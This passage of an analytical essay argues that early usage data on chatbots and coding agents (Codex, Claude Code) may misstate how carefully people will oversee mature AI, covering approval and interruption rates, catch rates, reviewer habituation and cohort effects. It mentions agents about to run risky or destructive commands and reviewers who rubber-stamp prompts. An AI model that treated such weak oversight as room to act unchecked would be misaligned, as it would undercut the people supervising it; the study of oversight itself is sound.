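# Why early deployment evidence may mislead about how mature AI gets used

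## Early evidence about AI use and what maturity would change

Early deployment evidence is what researchers learn about the use of a technology while the product, its users or both are still new. It makes up most of what is known about how people supervise artificial intelligence. Companies publish usage figures for products a few months old, and experimenters test people who have just been introduced to the tool. Employers, regulators and safety researchers use these findings to decide how much protection a human reviewer gives. But their decisions concern a later period of mature use, when the technology has become routine, has spread across the population and forms part of other work and products. Even if users check an AI system's work today, users in that period may not still do so.

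### Checking, relying and catching errors

Suppose a parent organising a school trip asks an AI system to turn forty permission forms into one list of allergies for the kitchen. Oversight means watching, approving, correcting or stopping what the system does. The parent exercises oversight by reading the list as it appears and telling the system to redo an entry. Verification is narrower. It means checking the output against a source other than the system itself, in this case the forms, so asking the system whether it is sure doesn't count.

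Reliance means acting on what the system produces. The parent relies on the list by sending it to the kitchen, which is usually what the tool is for. If the list is wrong, for example because it omits a nut allergy, sending it is overreliance. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that a person finds by checking, so a parent who finds seven of ten has a catch rate of 70%.

People can oversee an AI system for a long time without verifying its work, for example by approving every step based on the system's own summary. The catch rate, or the share of mistakes a checker finds, is also hard to measure in everyday life because someone has to know about all the mistakes. A parent who catches seven out of ten mistakes knows only about those seven.

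The system described so far could be a chatbot. It produces a list, and nothing happens until the parent acts on it. An agent could open the folder of forms, write the list and email it to the kitchen. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. It describes agents as systems to which people delegate multi-step tasks, and which use outside tools, inspect files and run commands along the way. The two categories overlap. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it) used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

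With a chatbot, a wrong output has consequences only after the person acts on it, so they have a chance to check it first. With an agent, they have that chance only if the designer included a pause. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive operations, with Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which proceeds by itself once a user has started it. A finding about how carefully people read chatbot answers may therefore have little bearing on oversight of Comet.

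### Where the evidence comes from

Usage logs are the records a product keeps of what people asked and what the system did. Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort Codex requests, so that no researcher had to read them, and reported which tasks people delegated and how many agents they ran at once. Logs capture behaviour at a scale no other method matches, but they don't record what people do outside the product. For example, the log is the same whether or not a parent takes the paper forms out of a drawer and compares them with the list.

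The companies also own the logs. Everyone who wrote the Codex study was working for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes that existing usage studies concentrate on US-based platforms. It also found little evidence about which environments agents can access, so even a complete record of requests may not show what an unchecked mistake would have affected.

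In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the task and knows every error in it, so it is possible to measure what share of the errors each participant catches. But participants have often used the tool for only an hour, they know they are being watched, and they lose little if they miss a mistake.

Surveys reach people whom logs and laboratory studies miss, including those who use no AI, but they depend on respondents' memories and the choice of questions. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults. Workers said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. The survey doesn't show how carefully they checked the outputs. A worker might compare every figure with its source and change nothing because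 all were correct, or rewrite every paragraph for tone without checking any figures. Only 6% of outputs were used with no change at all, which suggests that people at least read most of what they get.

Self-reported productivity gains are also hard to interpret. In a Gallup survey of employees who use AI, 21% of leaders reported an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of workers with no managerial role. Leaders may gain more, or they may have jobs in which nobody measures the gain, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

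The earliest evidence comes from trials before release. A developer or outside tester runs the system through chosen tasks, sometimes with a small group of users, and can record each action in detail and provoke failures that would be rare in normal use. Testers see how the system behaves and sometimes how a few selected people use it, but they can't observe the public's habits, which don't exist yet. The trials may also be unavailable to outsiders. For Perplexity's Comet, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no agent-specific safety evaluation and no third-party testing, though the company had published research on defending against malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

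### How early is early?

Chatbots have been in mass use for four years, so a study of ChatGPT users in late 2026 can include people with years of practice. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and, as CTV News reported, passed one billion active users less than four years later. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced more than 1.2 billion weekly active users at its developer day at the end of September 2026.

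Agents are much newer. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, OpenAI's Codex followed soon after, and desktop agent apps from both companies came only in 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, its agent for general office tasks, in July 2026. Within two weeks, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Sina put the pair above 35 million by the end of September. Even if every July user stayed, about seven in ten of the September users were not in the July count. An accurate study of agent users in July could therefore have been out of date by autumn.

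*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives Pew's exact figure for chatbot use as 49%, up from 33% in 2024. Pew reworded the question in between, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use a chatbot.

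Figures for AI use at work vary with the question asked. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two partner organisations in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. In an earlier Epoch AI survey, from March, half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks.

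One kind of AI use in Pew's data already looks mature. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, a larger share than use chatbots. So at least one adult in ten must be reading AI output without ever having taken up a chatbot. These people never had to decide to start using AI, and they may not have felt the wariness that comes with trying something new.

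### Four things that can change

Four things can change between early and mature use: who the users are, how experienced they are, what the product does, and what surrounds it. Any of these changes can bias an early finding in either direction. Codex is a useful case because so much about it changed within half a year.

Codex's first users were mostly software developers. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20% of users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Johnston and colleagues note that outputs are comparatively easy to verify in software development, where a developer can run the program and see whether it works. A contract clause can't be tested this way, so a high rate of checking among programmers could overstate how much the lawyers and recruiters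 who adopt AI later will check. Jones's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026), written for Gallup, also reports that workers who use AI are more likely to hold quality jobs already, and such jobs may leave more time and freedom to question an output.

Late adopters might equally be more suspicious of AI than early ones. When Pew asked Americans who don't use chatbots for their major reasons, data privacy and accuracy were the most common answers after lack of interest. If these people start using AI because an employer requires it, they may check its work more than the enthusiasts did, and evidence from the enthusiasts would then be too alarming. For agents, the worry about programmers is better supported, because growth outside software is already visible in the logs. It is still conjecture that the sceptics will start using AI, since about seven in ten non-users told Pew they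 were unlikely to do so within a year.

Early users change as they gain experience. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and tried more of the product's capabilities. Message counts don't show whether these users became better or worse at checking the answers. A newcomer may check because the tool is unfamiliar, then become complacent after several hundred good answers, monitoring a reliable system less than its remaining errors warrant. In that case, a study of newcomers overstates how careful people will be later. Alternatively, a newcomer may check badly, correcting the spelling but missing an invented reference, and learn over the months where this particular system tends to fail. The same study would then understate how well people will eventually catch errors.

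AI products sometimes change faster than their users do. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users gave Codex. In December 2025, 2.1% of users sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Reviewing a day's work is different from reading through a paragraph, so the rate at which users caught errors in the short tasks of 2025 may greatly overstate how many they would catch in long ones. People also run several agents side by side. During one week in June, nearly 28.6% of OpenAI's own staff had five or more running at once at some point, while about two-thirds of outside organisational users never ran two at once. Axios reported that a growing number of heavy users felt mentally fried from supervising several fast-moving streams of work.

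Product changes can also make old evidence too pessimistic. A newer model may no longer make the mistakes that participants in an earlier study missed, and designers can add links to sources, automatic tests or a request for approval before irreversible actions. When errors become rare enough, fewer of them get through even if people catch a smaller share. Some changes have nothing to do with ability. ChatGPT now carries advertisements, which are selected using the current conversation, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Studies of trust in ChatGPT from before the advertisements therefore describe a somewhat different product.

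How much people use an AI product depends heavily on its surroundings, which include employers' rules, the law and other software that does some of the checking. Over 28 days, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users on organisational accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI itself. Johnston and colleagues argue that if the model's ability alone drove adoption, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. They point to other influences, including access to files, managers' expectations, skills and review processes. Inside OpenAI, the share of legal and recruiting staff's AI output that came from Codex rose from about 20% to about 75% within a month, during a company-wide push with training sessions and regular feedback.

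Evidence from a setting like that may make future AI use look better than it will be. The paper presents OpenAI as a possible view of agent use once the obstacles to adoption have gone, and acknowledges that it is unrepresentative. But an ordinary firm could remove the obstacles without acquiring the expertise, and its training sessions may end with the pilot. Routine use can also remove unrecorded checks. In Epoch AI's July survey, 20% of employed adults said that AI now handled at least one task they or their team had once passed to a coworker or contractor. If that coworker used to ask about numbers that seemed puzzling, the work has lost a second reader.

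Households and workplaces can also take over work that individual users stop doing. Domestication theory, the study of how people fit a technology into their routines, rules and relationships, suggests that they will settle who checks what. A firm might run every agent's code through automatic tests, have a second system compare invoices with orders, and ask a person to look only at the disagreements. The firm's logs would then show employees approving nearly everything within seconds. This would look like a collapse of oversight compared with the careful reading they did in the first month, even though the firm might be catching more errors than before.

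## State what the early study measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of one agent, the coding tool Claude Code. Its main result about people is that experienced users let Claude act without asking them more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic concluded that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. If so, careful oversight could survive into mature use in a different form. But the figures could look the same if experienced users were catching fewer mistakes than they used to.

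### Two sets of records

The first source is Claude Code. Anthropic owns the product, so its researchers could follow whole sessions and see when users interrupted and whether they had turned off permission requests. Nearly all of the work in these sessions was software engineering.

The second source is Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own software. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or running a command. The calls came from thousands of customers, but nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic couldn't reliably group requests into sessions or see whether anyone at the customer's end later reviewed the results. Sampling individual calls also gives a coding job with hundreds of edits hundreds of times as many chances to appear as a job that needs one action.

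Claude did much of the measuring by classifying how complex each task was, whether a human had taken part, and why someone had interrupted. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

### What changed with experience

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which let Claude act without asking, in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

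Both comparisons cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. The study's "experienced" users therefore had a few months of very heavy use. Someone who opens Claude Code twice a week would take about seven years to reach 750 sessions, and the study doesn't show how that person would behave by then.

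Turn length is another indication of how much people delegate. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, perhaps because inexperienced newcomers kept joining. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Turn length by itself is weak evidence about oversight, because a person may watch a long turn throughout or leave while it runs.

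In the API sample, Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It couldn't test the second idea because it had no data on API users' tenure. The researchers found that Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none, so they treat the percentages as upper bounds. Any review that took place outside the records would go uncounted, which would bias the percentages downward.

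Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An earlier study of the staff, Anthropic (2025), found a similar pattern between February and August of that year. Human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the estimated task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. These employees were early adopters with early access to new models, so they are unusual even among programmers.

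Anthropic interprets more frequent interruptions by experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring, and less frequent interventions by its own staff as a sign that Claude needs less help. Both interpretations could be right, because the first compares customers with different levels of experience and the second compares months. But staff interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped checking Claude's work. The doubled success rate makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Claude was also the classifier that judged success, and a mistake that both it and the employee missed would have counted in Claude's favour.

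### Did experienced users turn to watching?

The rise from 5% to 9% is evidence that experienced users stay involved, because a user who switched off permission requests and then ignored the agent wouldn't interrupt it at all. The reasons for interrupting partly fit this reading. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

However, people may interrupt more often just because they no longer see permission requests. Suppose a user objects to what Claude is doing in nine of every hundred turns. With permission requests on, she stops four of those turns by refusing permission and five by interrupting. With requests off, she has to interrupt all nine. Her interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though she is as watchful as before. This is consistent with Anthropic's own explanation that newcomers interrupt less because people who approve each action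 rarely need to interrupt.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much this could explain. Full auto-approval about doubled, from 20% to 40% of sessions, and interruptions nearly doubled too. If users' habits within each kind of session never changed, and both kinds had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others to produce the whole rise, which is a very wide gap. But full auto-approval isn't the only way to get rid of requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that developers can also approve some kinds of action in advance. A user who did this for her twenty most common commands would see few requests and still not count as a full auto-approver. So the missing requests probably account for part of the rise, but it's hard to say how much. Comparing interruption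 rates within each approval setting, at the same tenure, would help.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic raises in a footnote. In its data, people interrupt more often as tasks get more complex. Harder tasks also tend to involve longer turns, but the interruption rate counts turns regardless of length. Suppose newcomers' turns contain five actions each and experienced users' turns contain twelve. Newcomers' five interruptions per hundred turns would then equal one per hundred actions, while experienced users' nine per hundred turns would equal only 0.75. Experienced users would be interrupting more turns but interrupting less often per action.

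The default settings also shaped the starting point, because the product required newcomers to approve each action. Some of them may have wanted to give Claude more independence from the first day, so the rise in auto-approval could reflect the time they took to find the setting rather than growing trust. This explains the rise in interruptions less well, unless those users were also the ones who liked to interrupt.

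Independent data only partly match Anthropic's. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, these developers interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and the rate was stable over time. Individual users could still have interrupted more as they gained experience, since new users may have joined throughout. But users interrupted Claude more often than it stopped to ask them for clarification, which it did in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found the reverse. Developers who volunteer for public logging may differ from ordinary customers, and the two teams may have counted differently, so at least one of these patterns depends on the sample or the counting method.

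Wu and colleagues come closest to asking people directly about watching. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 203 developers whose median experience with coding agents was 12 months, longer than anyone in Anthropic's comparison could have had with Claude Code. Of the developers surveyed, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy were more careful in some other respect, as one might expect if watching made up for looser approval. These developers also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they weren't more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

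The survey relies on what developers reported at one point in time, and Wu and colleagues leave open the hypothesis that people review requests less closely when they watch and interrupt the agent. Their results on why developers intervene are more informative. About two-thirds intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Redirecting an agent is useful, but a person can do it well and still miss a command that deletes the wrong folder.

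### Why these rates are not catch rates

Even if experienced users do watch more, we'd still need to know what share of errors they catch. An interruption rate doesn't measure this, because it is the number of interrupted turns divided by all turns, and neither number is a count of errors.

Logs of interruptions would show no difference between two developers who each interrupt nine turns out of a hundred, even if one catches a much larger share of her agent's errors. Suppose the first developer's agent makes an error in ten of the hundred turns, and eight of her interruptions stop one, so her catch rate is 80%. The second developer's agent makes an error in thirty turns. He interrupts six times because it is slow and three times because he has noticed an error, so his catch rate is 10%.

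The second developer is plausible. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 14%, people had already received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users, who interrupted 9% of turns, had the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they would have interrupted to add missing context or make corrections in only about 3% of turns. In some of those turns, the user would have forgotten to mention something and Claude would have made no mistake.

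Interruption counts also leave out anything people notice after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to find prompts in which users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after a turn had ended. Such pushback followed about 46% of turns, roughly ten times the interruption rate, and it was about as common when the agent wrote practically all the code. A developer who lets Claude finish and then reads the result carefully would rarely interrupt, so the interruption rate would understate her oversight. The pushback rate doesn't show what share of errors users caught, because nobody counted the errors that passed without complaint.

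Approval rates, similarly, don't measure how well users catch dangerous actions. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and the company now offers automated approval. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts and refuses seven. If seven of the requested actions were dangerous, she could have refused all of them or none of them. We can calculate the largest share she could have stopped only if we know how many actions were dangerous. If there were fourteen, her seven refusals stopped at most half of them at the prompt.

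A later figure for the approval rate is 97%, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, highlights another Anthropic figure, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Users are more likely to find something to disagree with in a plan than in a request to list the files in a folder. A single approval rate would therefore depend heavily on the mix of plans and routine requests Claude produced.

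Anthropic's auto-approval curve would rise in the same way whether users were steadily gaining trust, as Anthropic infers, or becoming less careful. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by about a fifth between reviewers' earliest and latest work. The researchers think habituation under a growing workload best fits these results, meaning that reviewers responded less to the pull requests as they saw more of them. But the study didn't measure code quality.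 If the agents improved, good reviewers should also have approved more and commented less.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, suggests that other easily recorded signs of care are poor substitutes for the catch rate. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied a lot. The researchers also reject a correct final result as a measure of oversight. The agent may have made no mistake, in which case a careless person and a careful one finish with the same working program. Seeded errors, known mistakes planted among the real outputs, would help to tell the two people apart.

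### Experience is not the same as expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) followed the February study and covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It connects the kind of user with how the session ended, but it does not fill the gap in the February study because it compares users by expertise, which here does not mean how long they have used Claude Code.

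Claude rated each user's apparent expertise at their task, from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who has never written code, but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and spots the case it gets wrong, would count as an expert. These ratings would be the same even if the accountant were using Claude Code for the first time and the engineer had used it every day for a year.

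A typical prompt led Claude to take about five actions in a novice session and twelve in an expert session. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the person is judged to have achieved their aim and there is at least one firm piece of evidence, such as passing tests. Only 15% of novice sessions met that standard, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences between sessions.

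A working knowledge of the subject seems to matter a good deal, and deep mastery adds only a little more. People judging mature use therefore shouldn't treat years of use as a substitute for knowledge, since someone could use an agent for years mostly on tasks they don't understand well. Long practice might still teach users something about how the agent behaves, but the June study can't show whether it does. It covered about 235,000 people, who averaged 1.7 sessions each, too few to observe most of them learning.

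The study also doesn't show that experts catch a larger share of errors. Claude identified experts partly by what they asked it to verify and by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them, so a finding that experts corrected Claude more would partly repeat the definition of an expert. Anthropic also didn't know what happened after a session, including whether anyone used the code. Passing tests are better evidence that code works than a satisfied user is, but a program can pass all its tests and still fail on a new customer's data.

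### A template for restating a finding

A reader can turn a headline about AI use into a claim to compare with a later situation by answering five questions. The table gives the answers for the main findings from the February and June studies.

| Question | Approval and interruption by tenure | Success by expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Which users? | People who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, mostly doing software work | About 235,000 Claude Code users, whose expertise Claude rated from their sessions |
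| What tenure? | From around 10 sessions to 750, all within five months | Not part of the comparison |
| Which product version and defaults? | Releases from late 2025 to early 2026, with manual approval as the default | Releases from October 2025 to April 2026, with manual approval as the default |
| Which behaviour? | Letting Claude act without permission requests, and interrupting its turns | Directing Claude through a task, with more or less work per prompt |
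| Which outcome did nobody measure? | The share of Claude's errors that users caught | The share of errors caught, and how the work performed after the session |

A report can replace "experienced users supervise agents more actively" with what the study measured. Among people who joined Claude Code after mid-September 2025, when it asked for permission by default, those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Nobody measured what share of the errors either group caught.

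The row on versions and defaults already limits how we can use the February figures. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start with automated approval. A newcomer who never opens the settings therefore gets few permission requests. In 2025, only the more trusting users worked that way. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. A researcher who compared this year's newcomers with last year's could easily mistake the effect of the new default for a change in the users themselves.

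## Separate experience from changes in users and products

Average user behavior can also change because a product's mix of users changes. Imagine an AI tool whose new users check 80% of its outputs, while people who have used it for a year check 50%. During rapid growth, nine in ten users are new, and the average is 77% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50). When growth ends and nine in ten have used the tool for a year, the average is 53%. It has fallen by 24 points even though neither group's rate has changed.

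Growth in users can also hide a decline in checking. With equal numbers of new and one-year users, the average is 65%. When a rush of sign-ups makes nine in ten users new, the average rises to 77%, even if each user checks a little less every month. Weekly users of OpenAI's agents more than tripled between July and September 2026, so a steady average among agent users that summer would have been poor evidence that individuals stayed careful.

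Averaging over outputs instead of users makes little difference in this example. If one-year users send 50% more messages than new users, which is the increase OpenAI found after six months, the two averages become 76% and 52%.

Researchers can address this problem by reporting the checking rate separately by how long people have been users. A researcher who knew the rates of 80% and 50% during the growth period could have predicted the later average of 53%, assuming that newcomers would behave after a year as the one-year users did then.

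### Tenure, calendar date and start date

People who have used a product for a year have more experience than newcomers, but they also started earlier, perhaps because they were keener or had more technical jobs. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of experience. Following the newcomers for a year doesn't either, because the product will have changed by then.

Demographers face the same difficulty when they compare people of different ages, and call it the age-period-cohort problem. Age is time since birth, period is the date of measurement, and cohort is the year of birth. For an AI product, tenure (time since first use) replaces age, and the start date replaces the year of birth. A tenure effect, such as growing complacency, comes from experience. A calendar effect comes from a change that reaches all users at the same time, such as a new model or a software update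 halfway through a driving trial. A start-date effect is a lasting difference between people who joined at different times.

The start date always equals the calendar date minus tenure. Someone with six months' tenure in June 2026 must have started in December 2025, so nobody can find two users who differ in only one of the three. To see what this does to an analysis, give each of them a straight-line effect on the share of outputs people check:

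checking = m + a × tenure + b × calendar date + c × start date

Here m is a starting level, and a, b and c are changes in percentage points per year. Now pick any number k, add it to a and c, and subtract it from b. The predicted checking rate changes by

k × tenure − k × calendar date + k × start date = k × (tenure − calendar date + start date)

Tenure plus start date equals the calendar date, so the bracket is zero and the prediction stays the same. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, explain that the model fits the data equally well for every value of k. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help determine k.

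The same figures can even be consistent with experience making people either more or less careful. Suppose people who joined in January 2025 checked 80% of outputs that month. In January 2026, they checked 50%, while that month's newcomers checked 80%. All three explanations in the table fit these figures exactly.

| Explanation | Effect of a year's tenure (a) | Effect of a calendar year (b) | Effect of starting a year later (c) |
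|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | −30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Changed product | 0 | −30 points | +30 points |
| Hidden learning | +10 points | −40 points | +40 points |

Under "changed product", experience has no effect on checking. A change in the product made everyone check less, but the newcomers of 2026 were more careful than those of 2025, so both groups checked at the same rate. Under "hidden learning", experience makes people more careful, but the product change reduces checking by more. Both need two opposing changes to cancel exactly among newcomers, so complacency is the simplest explanation. It is a reasonable first guess for that reason, but the figures fit the other two explanations just as well.

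Fosse and Winship note that if all three trends continue in a straight line, every explanation gives the same forecast. But forecasts of mature use depend heavily on the explanation, because some of the trends stop. If the product stopped changing in January 2026, users who started that month would check 50% of outputs a year later under complacency, 80% under "changed product" and 90% under "hidden learning".

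Common study designs measure combinations of these effects. A survey on a single day compares people who started at different times and so have different tenures, which means the difference it measures per year of tenure is a − c. A study that follows one cohort measures a + b, because its members gain experience while the product changes. In the example, both quantities equal −30 points under every explanation.

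OpenAI's six-month rise in messages combines any effect of experience with any effect of product changes over the same period. The sample covered accounts created from 15 October 2025 onwards, with activity up to 31 May 2026. Only people who joined by about the end of November could reach six months, which they did between mid-April and the end of May. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the company released a new image model in April, after which requests involving images and other media became the fastest-growing kind of use. Some of the extra messages may therefore have come from the new model, regardless of users' experience. In an earlier summary of ChatGPT use, OpenAI attributed rising activity within cohorts to both better models and the discovery of new uses.

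A user population's behaviour can change even if no individual's does. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) sorted users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot by the quarter of their first conversation. It found that the population's trends reflected differences between people who started at different times rather than changes in individual users. This is consistent with the worry about extrapolating from early cohorts, though conversation records don't show whether anyone checked the answers. A flat individual trajectory also doesn't rule out an effect of experience, because new models could have pushed behaviour the other way by about as much.

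### Assumptions that break the tie

Researchers can learn some things without extra assumptions, because only the straight-line effects are impossible to separate. If checking drops steeply in users' first two weeks and then levels off, whatever month they joined, the bend comes from tenure. If checking falls suddenly on the day of an update among both new and experienced users, the fall comes from the calendar date. Gradual curves are harder to interpret because, as Bell (2020) warns in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, their meaning depends on the unknown straight line underneath. An upward bend after three months might mean that checking is recovering, or only that it is declining more slowly.

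A researcher needs knowledge from outside the data to separate the straight-line trends. One way is to fix one of the three slopes. If a company kept the same model, interface and defaults for six months, it may be reasonable to assume that b is zero, and following a single cohort would then measure the effect of tenure. The assumption could still fail, for instance if employers tightened their rules during those months.

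Bell recommends stating such assumptions openly because the result depends on them. In his research on mental health over the life course, he assumed there was no calendar trend. This assumption turned a U-shape, in which mental health worsens until midlife and then improves, into a more continuous decline.

Often nobody can defend an exact value, but a range may be enough. The one-year change in the example is a + b = −30. If product changes lowered checking by between 0 and 10 points, experience lowered it by between 20 and 30. Fosse and Winship favour such bounds because they require weaker assumptions than exact values do. Assuming that experience never makes people more careful could narrow the range further, but whether it does is usually what researchers are trying to find out.

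Another approach is to replace the calendar date with measurements of what it stands for, such as the model's error rate and the number of approval requests each user sees. Neither is likely to change in a perfectly straight line over time. This separates the effects only if the measurements capture every way the date influences checking. A company planning a new study could also randomise start dates so that the cohorts are alike at the outset.

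Statistical software will often produce an answer without any of this work. For example, an analyst might group start dates into quarters but leave tenure and calendar date in weeks. The grouping breaks the exact relationship between the three, so the software can estimate a separate effect for each. Bell explains that these groupings look harmless but are strong assumptions, and that a different grouping can fit the data equally well yet give very different results. He also criticises a popular multilevel model because it usually sets the cohort trend to zero. For an AI product, that would mean assuming no steady change in the kind of person who signs up.

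Counting sessions instead of months, as the February study of Claude Code did, also partly separates experience from join date and calendar date. Two people who joined on the same day may have had 50 and 750 sessions by the same date. But such a light user and such a heavy one probably differed in their jobs and enthusiasm before either opened the product.

### Who stays

People with long tenure are also the people who didn't leave. Suppose a hundred people start using an agent. Fifty always check 80% of its outputs and the other fifty always check 40%, so the average is 60%. Within a year, thirty of the careful users quit because checking takes longer than doing the work themselves, and ten of the others quit too. The sixty who remain check 53% of outputs on average, although none of them has changed how much they check.

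Drop-out could just as easily raise the average. If thirty of the less careful users quit after an embarrassing mistake and only ten of the careful users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 67%.

Comparing the remaining users with their own first month removes this error, because it would show no change in either case. But it doesn't show how the users who left would have behaved. In the case where careful users quit, the average for all hundred a year later could have been anywhere from 32%, if the forty who left would have checked nothing, to 72%, if they would have checked everything.

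How much the missing forty matter depends on who will use the mature product. If people who dislike the agent can keep avoiding it, the sixty who stayed are the right group to study. If their employers later require them to use it, the forty will come back, and a study of the sixty will have left them out.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points within narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, kind of use and country. Anthropic considers this consistent with people learning by doing.

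The adjustments make the tasks more alike, but the people doing them may still differ. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical and that it didn't observe people who had signed up a year earlier and since stopped. To estimate roughly how strong drop-out would have to be to explain the result by itself, suppose that half of all new users succeed in 80% of conversations and half in 60%, and that nobody improves. For those who stay to do 4 points better than newcomers, seven in ten of them must come from the more successful half, which means that users in that half must be more than twice as likely to stay as the others. That is a large difference, though not an absurd one for a chatbot people can abandon at any time. I think drop-out and learning both contribute, but we can't tell from the February data how much of the 4-point difference is due to each.

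People can also disappear from one product's data while still using AI elsewhere. Anthropic found that coding was moving from Claude's chat product to its API, where Claude Code makes up much of the traffic. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the chat product and rose by 14% in the API. Someone who studied only the chat product might conclude that its users were losing interest in programming. If the programmers who moved had checked Claude's work more carefully than other users did, the average level of checking in the chat product would also have fallen.

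### Who adopts first

Early studies can only describe the people and organisations that adopted first. An energy-saving programme offers an unusually good measure of how much this can mislead. Opower, a company working with American electric utilities, mailed households a letter that compared their electricity use with that of a hundred neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggested ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2012) collects results from 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households.

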